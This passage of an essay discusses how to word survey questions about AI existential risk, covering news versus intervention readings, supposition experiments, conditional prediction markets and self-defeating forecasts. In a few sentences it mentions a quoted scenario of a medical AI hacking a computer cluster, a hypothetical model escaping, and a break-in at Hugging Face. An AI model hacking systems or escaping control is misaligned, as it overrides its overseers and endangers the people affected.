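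The news reading can fail badly here. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a one-in-a-million chance that a large asteroid is on a collision course this century, that governments launch a mission if and only if there is one, and that missions work nine times in ten. The all-things-considered risk is 1 in 10 million, and cancelling all missions would raise it to 1 in a million. But the risk given that governments launch a mission is 1 in 10, and the risk given that they don't is zero, because they only hold back when no asteroid is coming.

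The reader thought AI was a harder case than asteroids or climate change because without human activity there would be no AI and no risk. Forecasters might instead imagine AI growing more capable without growing safer, but companies make their systems controllable partly because customers want products that work. The reader concluded that without a clear "no mitigation" baseline, the probabilistic approach to AI risk is surely "entirely useless".

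That goes too far. It is a good argument against asking for the risk with no safety work at all, but a minister considering a treaty only has to compare a world with the treaty to a similar world without it. Companies can keep making controllable products in both worlds.

### Wordings for news and for change

*Conditionals and the Hierarchy of Causal Queries* (Skovgaard-Olsen, Stephan and Waldmann, 2021) quotes Pearl's examples of the two readings, which involve a garden sprinkler. We can ask whether the pavement would be slippery if we "find" the sprinkler off, or if we "make sure" that it is off. The sprinkler may be a clue to the weather if we find it off, but not if we switch it off ourselves.

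The treaty question suggested earlier, about a ban on large training runs, allows either reading. A version for news could be:

> Suppose you learn on 31 December 2027 that the treaty has taken effect. Take into account anything you would infer from this about how dangerous AI has turned out to be. What is the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe in the following three years?

A version for change could be:

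> Suppose the treaty takes effect on 31 December 2027 for reasons unrelated to how dangerous AI is. Both governments enforce it, and nothing else important in the world changes. What is the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe in the following three years?

The clause about no other important changes comes from the 2020 survey by Clarke and colleagues, who used it when asking about a future without one community's safety work. A question about a treaty also has to say whether governments enforce it, because in an easy world where nobody is worried, they might sign it and then ignore it. The word "important" is vague too. A treaty that works would presumably slow AI progress, which is an important change, but respondents should count that slowdown because the treaty causes it. A longer clause could tell them to keep everything the same except what follows from the treaty.

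Mixing the readings within one survey can hide an effect almost completely. The earlier question about frozen laws includes an instruction to infer nothing from the standstill, which selects the change reading. A respondent in the hard-and-easy example would therefore answer 32.5%. If the same respondent then read a question about a strong response as news, they would answer 32.4%, and the response would appear to achieve almost nothing.

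Researchers who want both readings could describe the two kinds of world and ask about each separately. Each respondent would have to give seven numbers: the chance of a hard world, the chance of a response in each kind, and the risk in each kind with and without a response. Both readings can be calculated from these numbers. But "hard to control" would need a definition that respondents could apply, and seven numbers is a lot to ask for instead of one.

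### Can people follow the instructions?

Bonanno's *Supposing and learning* distinguishes between learning, which is receiving reliable information that something is true, and supposing, which is reasoning about what would be the case if it were true. Survey respondents can only suppose, because no one can yet reliably tell them whether there will be a treaty next year. If they supposed perfectly, their answer to the news question would be the probability they would give after actually learning of the treaty.

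Zhao, Crupi and colleagues (2012), in *Updating*, found that people don't do this. In one experiment, 60 Princeton students estimated probabilities about the 1992 American presidential election. Twenty watched the experimenter look up whether Bill Clinton had won or lost one swing state, then estimated the chance of the same result in another. Another twenty only supposed the first result, and the last twenty heard nothing about a first state.

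| Group | Average probability for the second state |
|---|---|
| Learned the first result | 64% |
| Supposed the first result | 53% |
| No first result | 51% |

The students' answers hardly changed when they supposed a result, but shifted by 13 points when they learned it. Zhao and colleagues suggest that people may be unable to imagine what they would think if they really believed the supposition.

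The supposers moved about a sixth as far as the learners. If respondents to an AI survey are similar, they will infer too little from the news of a response. In the hard-and-easy example, someone who should raise their chance of a hard world from 50% to 80% would raise it only to about 55%, and would answer 23% instead of 32.4%. That is close to the 21% for the change reading, even though the person was trying to follow the news instruction.

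This is only a rough guide, because the groups were small and the effect wasn't the same in every experiment. In two others, students saw a deck of cards, drew one and estimated the probability of what was on one half of it. Some had learned what was on the other half, while others only supposed it. Those who supposed it missed the true probability by an average of 16 percentage points against 9 in the first experiment, and 21 against 13 in the second. But their average answers were almost the same as those of the students who had learned it, and in the first experiment the supposers' average answers were further from 50%.

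Grammar may help a little with separating news from change. Eva, Shear and Fitelson, in *Four Approaches to Supposition*, distinguish "indicative" from "subjunctive" suppositions, roughly "if governments have signed a treaty" from "if governments were to sign a treaty". But people don't reliably read a plain "if" as news. Michael Zhao, in *Intervention and the Probabilities of Indicative Conditionals*, discusses plain "if" sentences whose intuitive probability differs from the conditional probability.

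An experiment by Skovgaard-Olsen and colleagues comes closer to the problem in the AI question. They showed people an animated machine in which a falling bowling ball sets off two separate chains of events, one ending with a yellow basketball falling and the other with a red one. The yellow ball's fall is a sign that the red ball will fall, but doesn't cause it to. A visible danger can likewise lead to both a treaty and a catastrophe.

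Participants rated the probability of two statements. The first was that if the yellow ball falls, the red one drops into the basket. The second was that if someone had glued the yellow ball in place, the red one would not have dropped. They rated the second statement 11 points lower on average, so they distinguished a sign from a cause to some extent. But they still gave it a probability of nearly 50%, even though gluing one ball in place doesn't affect the other. When participants were asked directly whether the yellow ball had caused the red one to drop, 53 put the probability at 75% or more and 54 put it at 20% or less.

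Even some of the safety researchers in Bensinger's survey imagined further changes that the instructions had ruled out, so a general survey shouldn't rely on a single clause to prevent this. It could ask afterwards, "Did the treaty in this question make you think AI was more dangerous, less dangerous or neither?" Anyone who followed the change instruction should choose "neither".

### Do conditional prediction markets do better?

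In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay, say, $1 if an event happens, and the price serves as an estimate of the event's probability. A conditional market cancels all trades and refunds the money unless some other event happens first. The economist Robin Hanson has proposed governing by such markets, a system he calls futarchy, in which a government would choose the policy with the best forecast.

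Dynomight objects that the prices give P(A | B) when the government needs P(A | do(B)). In a market on nuclear war, conditional on President Trump sending American forces to enforce a no-fly zone over Ukraine, traders would consider the danger of combat with Russia. They would also reason that a president who gave that order might be inclined to do other dangerous things, and the price would reflect both considerations. Anders_H (2015), in *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, had made the same general point with an imaginary American election in which a society that follows the markets makes the wrong decision.

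Letting the market make the decision doesn't remove the problem, as Dynomight shows with two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of being a coin that always lands heads, and otherwise it always lands tails. The coin whose contracts trade at the higher price gets flipped, and holders of the other coin's contracts get their money back. Coin A is the better choice, but traders may pay more for B because they win if it always lands heads, and if somebody discovers that it always lands tails, its price collapses and they get a refund.

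Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, accepts that prices can go wrong in this way. Someone turned the coins into a real market in which the truth about coin B came out a day before the close, and traders bid B far above A, as Dynomight had predicted. Hanson replies that the bias arises only if traders set the price before information arrives that somebody then uses to decide. To prevent this, governments can announce the time of a decision just before they make it and let people with inside information trade. Making some decisions at random also works, because a random decision reveals nothing.

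Hanson's answer is convincing for a decision on a known day, but a survey about a future treaty has the order of events he warns against. Respondents answer in 2026, a year of test results and accidents follows, and then governments decide. Asking a panel just before the decision would help. If everyone already knew by then that the world was a hard one, they would learn nothing more from a signature, and the panel would put the risk at 40% with the treaty and 60% without it. The panel would also need to know what the governments know, since a government that halts AI training may have seen secret evidence of danger.

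A survey can ask people to imagine that a coin toss decided whether the treaty took effect, even though no government will choose its AI policy that way. This may be the simplest way to explain the change reading to someone new to it. Markets also have difficulty with questions about extinction, because nobody would be left to collect a payout.

### Are the numbers too unreliable to use?

Narayanan and Kapoor would reject both readings as a basis for policy. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic only with past cases, a trusted model, or personal judgement backed by a record of success. Forecasts of asteroid impacts can use the first two. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones, and physicists can use data from nuclear tests to estimate how much dust would ruin world agriculture. AI catastrophe has no past cases,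 and its course depends on technology and governance, for which nobody has a comparable model.

Track records don't help much either, because they can't show whether a forecaster exaggerates rare dangers. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, one of whom never reports a figure below 1%. With a standard scoring rule, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the other would score better. They add that governments owe an explanation to the people a policy burdens, and that a number nobody can justify isn't an explanation.

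The effect of a response is even harder to check than the risk itself, because nobody will observe both the world with the treaty and the world without it. Narayanan and Kapoor still write that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk, and promise to argue for this in a later essay. Another reader objected that someone who distrusts all the estimates can't be confident of this one. The objection is fair unless the later argument rests on better evidence than the forecasts do.

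They recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. Separate figures for hard and easy worlds can help identify such policies. In the example, the response removes 20 points of risk in a hard world and 3 in an easy one. A minister who doesn't know whether the chance of a hard world is 10% or 90% can still see that the response lowers the risk by between 4.7 and 18.3 points. That may be enough to justify a cheap measure, though perhaps not a worldwide halt.

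### Modelling the effect of a training delay

Narayanan and Kapoor do see a use for forecasts of AI milestones, such as scores on ability tests or economic effects. A response's effect on a milestone is also easier to model than its effect on the risk of extinction.

For example, Anthropic decided to delay its next training run by at least six weeks. Its other research continues meanwhile. Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, reports that in the group's model the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, which the group thinks is a slight underestimate. The group also modelled waiting periods, during which a company may not use a new model to help develop more capable ones.

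| Measure | Full automation of AI research arrives later by | Automation of nearly all white-collar work arrives later by |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90-day waiting period | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are also medians, with wide uncertainty. The group generously assumes that the longer waiting period starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

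The estimates compare the course of events with each measure to the course without it, and leave out anything the company's decision to act might reveal about the risk. In this case the decision may not have been much of a warning, since by Amodei's account no incident prompted it. If Anthropic had delayed the run because a model had escaped, news of the delay would have given people good reason to worry more, even though the delay itself would still have helped.

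A delay measured in days still has to be converted into a reduction in risk. Suppose that a year's delay would remove a tenth of the risk and that shorter delays help in proportion. A three-day delay would then remove less than a thousandth of the risk. But if Anthropic's safety work during the delay makes its next AI model safer, a forecasting model that only predicts when capabilities arrive won't include that benefit.

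## Can a forecast allow for the response it provokes?

A forecast can cause a response. Suppose a panel of experts announces a 30% risk of an AI catastrophe, and alarmed legislators pass a strict law that cuts the risk to 10%. If the panel meant 30% as an all-things-considered figure, it should have allowed for the law. But if the panel had allowed for the law and announced 10%, the legislators might not have passed it, leaving the risk at 30%.

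### Warnings and predictions

*Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (Schubert, 2016) distinguishes a "pure" prediction, which is what the speaker would bet on, from a warning, which is what the speaker thinks will happen unless people take appropriate action. A pure prediction is an all-things-considered figure, and a warning is close to a no-new-intervention figure.

People often turn a forecast into a warning, or the reverse. Evan Hubinger's estimate became a warning when Maxwell's article added "without proper safeguards". The opposite happened to the economist Thomas Malthus, whom people remember for predicting that the world would run out of food. One reader of Schubert's post pointed out that Malthus expected this only if the population grew without limit, and that he thought such growth could be avoided.

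Speakers also have a motive to blur warnings and predictions. As Schubert notes, "disaster will come if nobody acts" is not very frightening, because everyone knows that somebody will act. A flat prediction of disaster is more likely to make people act, and may then turn out wrong because they did. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* describes the same dilemma among climate scientists, who worry that a forecast that allows for society's efforts will reduce the fear that motivates those efforts. A survey respondent who thinks this way may give a warning when the question asks for a prediction.

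### Do people underrate the response?

Schubert believes forecasters too often assume people will sleepwalk into a disaster, and calls this "sleepwalk bias". Karl Marx, for example, predicted that the ruling classes would fail to avert a bloody revolution. Other examples are predictions that the world would run out of resources, and the fear that computers would fail at the start of 2000. Schubert thinks most or all of these could have ended in catastrophe if people hadn't worked hard to prevent it.

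Schubert gives two causes. Extending a trend is easier than working out how people will try to stop it, and people confuse warnings with predictions. Only the first makes people's actual expectations too gloomy. Someone who expects society to act but states a warning has not underestimated society's response, and a clearer question would correct their answer.

One reader replied by listing disasters that people failed to prevent. Diplomats had more than a month to stop the First World War. Hitler's generals didn't talk him out of invading the Soviet Union while Germany was still fighting Britain. The *Titanic* took over two and a half hours to sink, but its lifeboats left partly empty. Before the financial crisis of 2008, traders believed the monetary authorities had solved the problem of recessions. Schubert answered that people do sometimes sleepwalk into disaster, but less often than others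 expect. This bias in expectations is only one reason to worry less about existential risk, and there may be stronger reasons to worry more. Schubert adds that people who study these risks may have overcome the bias or even overcorrected for it.

Lists of examples can't settle how common the bias is. Another reader suggested collecting a representative sample of predictions and warnings, which would be hard. Even with such a sample, when a feared disaster doesn't happen, it can be difficult to tell whether people prevented it or the danger was small all along.

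Schubert expects that society is more likely to sleepwalk into a disaster that comes too fast, is hard to see coming, matters less to voters than immediate concerns, or is technically harder to prevent than people first thought. Conflicts and free-riding also make sleepwalking more likely. Several of these conditions could apply to AI, so it isn't an easy case for optimism about society's response.

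*My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* (2023) predicts that AI policy will become much stricter as AI becomes a larger part of people's lives. It also quotes a scenario in which a medical AI hacks a large computer cluster and contacts ordinary people about an unspecified experiment, and the public soon forgets. Schubert found this implausible and expected more alarm. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 gives some support to both views. Campaigners and politicians were still demanding action months later, but none of the bills before Congress had become law by early December.

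### Finding a figure that comes true

Even a forecaster who knows exactly how society will react has to choose a figure to publish. Suppose the true risk is 0.4 minus half the published figure. Publishing 40% lowers the risk to 20%, and publishing 20% leaves it at 30%. If p is the published figure, it comes true when

p = 0.4 − 0.5p

which gives p = 0.4 / 1.5, or about 26.7%. Announcing 26.7% produces a risk of 26.7%, with the public's reaction included.

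Now suppose that a government acts only if the published figure exceeds 20%, and that its action cuts the risk from 30% to 10%.

| Published figure | Government's reaction | True risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | None | 30% |
| 20% | None | 30% |
| 21% | Acts | 10% |
| 30% | Acts | 10% |

No published figure is right. Any figure up to 20% is too low, and any figure above 20% is too high.

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern concluded that reliable economic forecasting was impossible, because an authoritative forecast would change the economy it described. Grunberg and Modigliani replied in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954) that a correct public forecast of prices can exist even when people react to it. Herbert Simon reached the same conclusion that year about election forecasts that lead voters to support the leader or the underdog.

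Their condition is that the outcome changes continuously with the forecast, without jumps. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, explain why with a drawing. The published figure runs along the bottom of a square and the true risk up the side, both from 0 to 100%. A forecast comes true where the two are equal, which is on the diagonal. Anyone who draws a line from the left edge to the right without leaving the square or lifting the pencil must touch the diagonal. In the government example, anyone drawing the line has to lift the pencil at a published figure of 20%, where the true risk drops from 30% to 10% and skips over the diagonal.

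### How strong is that reply?

Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, maintains that for most self-defeating public forecasts, at least one correct prediction exists. A reader of *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* makes the same point and treats exceptions as unusual, giving the example of a friend who deliberately runs a race in a different time from the one you predicted.

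A law either passes or fails, which looks like a jump. But forecasters seldom know exactly what figure would persuade a government. Suppose the chance of action rises steadily from zero at a published 15% to certainty at 25%. Publishing 20% then gives an even chance of action, and the risk is 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 10%, or 20%. The jump has gone, and a correct figure exists. (Existence isn't guaranteed in more complicated settings. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist even in otherwise well-behaved model economies.)

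Finding the figure is harder. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, objects that forecasters would need to know how people react, including how far they believe the forecast, and may never learn this. Trial and error doesn't always help. In the first example, repeated surveys that each published the latest risk would approach 26.7%, going from 40% to 20%, 30%, 25% and 27.5%. In the example with the gradual threshold, they would move away from the correct 20%, going from 21% to 18%, 24% and 12%. Both sequences assume that society reacts afresh to each survey. If a law stays in force once passed, a second survey can report the lower risk.

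A question can also have several correct forecasts. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper's AI that predicts whether customers will rush to withdraw their money from a bank. The prediction influences the customers, so a forecast of 10%, 60% or 90% would be correct once published. Forecasts about AI might similarly encourage a dangerous race. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Elon Musk has indicated that he is taking part in the race to superintelligence because he believes it would happen without him.

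### Accurate but harmful forecasts

Machine-learning researchers now study the same feedback under the name "performative prediction". *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) defines this as prediction that influences the outcome it aims to predict. For instance, if a bank's model rates a borrower as risky, the bank charges more interest, and the borrower becomes more likely to default. The paper calls a model "performatively stable" if it is the best fit to the data that its own use produces. Repeatedly retraining a model on new data leads to a stable version under certain conditions, including that people's behaviour isn't too sensitive to the model.

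*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) offers an answer to the problem of jumps. It proves that a forecaster who chooses at random between figures can be right on average even if no single figure is right. In the government example, the forecaster could toss a coin and publish either 20% or 20.1%. The average risk would be 20%, very close to the average published figure of 20.05%.

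That would be a bad way to advise a government. A survey about catastrophe publishes only one result, so its errors can't average out over a long series. Half the time, the country would be left with a 30% risk that the government would have cut to 10% if the coin had landed the other way. Perdomo also warns that predictions can match outcomes and still be undesirable. A forecaster who cared only about reducing the risk would publish 30% and be pleased when it proved wrong. This would do harm later if the government noticed and stopped trusting the forecasts.

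Paying forecasters for accuracy doesn't ensure honesty either. Oesterheld and colleagues show that standard scoring rules can reward an expert for publishing a figure the expert knows will be wrong. If the penalty in the first example is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting a catastrophe as 1 and no catastrophe as 0, the expert minimizes the average penalty by publishing 32.5%, although the true risk would then be 23.75%. Exaggerating lowers the penalty because it makes the catastrophe less likely, and rarer events are easier to predict.

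### Publishing the warning and the forecast

*Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* proposes publishing conditional figures instead. In the government example, a panel would report that the risk is 30% without government action and 10% with it. Both figures remain correct whatever the government does after reading them. The Delphi study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, already reports its results this way.

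Such figures are also more useful to the government. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) argues that forecasts have historically been neglected partly because they did not show how decisions affect outcomes, and it therefore recommends conditional questions.

Publishing conditional figures can change the probability that the government acts, so the overall forecast is still subject to feedback. Suppose the government acts whenever the risk without action is above 20%. The panel can then publish 30% without action, 10% with action and 10% overall, and all three will be right. But if ministers look only at the overall figure, they will be reassured and do nothing, and the overall forecast will be wrong because the risk will be 30%. Schubert's point that people discount warnings beginning "if no action is taken" is a reason to fear this. Printing the 30%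 figure as prominently as the overall one might help, although ministers could still ignore it.

A conditional figure can also look wrong if people forget the condition. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) gives the example of a disease forecast that leads to drastic public health measures and then appears to have been wrong. The Imperial College team projected how many people would die in Great Britain if no one took precautions, so the lower death toll after people took them doesn't refute the projection.

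### Do surveys move policy enough to matter?

Most predictions have little influence on what they predict. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* gives the example of the footballer Mohamed Salah, who doesn't decide he needn't score just because forecasters expect Liverpool to win. Governments may respond more to events than to forecasts. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* argues that Americans knew about Soviet scientific advances before the Sputnik satellite but stayed complacent. After the launch, the annual budget of the US National Science Foundation tripled by 1959.

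Suppose raising a survey's published figure by ten percentage points makes a strong response one point more likely, and the response would cut the risk by ten points. Publishing the higher figure then lowers the true risk by a tenth of a point, which is far too small to notice in a survey whose respondents round to the nearest five points.

Many warnings together may have a larger effect. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* supports its case for a treaty partly with warnings from scientists and company heads and with the 2023 AI Impacts survey, in which 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. Forecasts could also become more influential. *Save 2050* (2026) argues that the falling cost of AI prediction makes a platform for collecting forecasts commercially viable, and that organisations could use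 those forecasts in their daily decisions.

### What to tell respondents

An all-things-considered question should therefore include reactions to warnings in general, as Ord's estimate does, but leave out reactions to the survey itself. Otherwise each respondent has to guess the survey's result, which depends on what everyone else guesses. The all-things-considered wording suggested earlier could end with two more sentences:

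> Allow for how people may react to warnings about AI, including other forecasts. Assume that the results of this survey have no effect.

In an ordinary survey, the second sentence changes the answer too little to measure. It would matter if a government had promised to act on the panel's figure. In the threshold example, respondents who followed the instruction would answer 30%, and publishing that figure would make it wrong. In such a case, the organisers should ask for the risk with and without the government's action, and publish both answers.

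The government could also avoid the problem by tying its law to something a survey can't change. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests observable triggers for revising plans, such as AI systems completing software projects that take several weeks without human help. If the law used a trigger like that, a panel could publish its forecast without affecting whether the law took effect.
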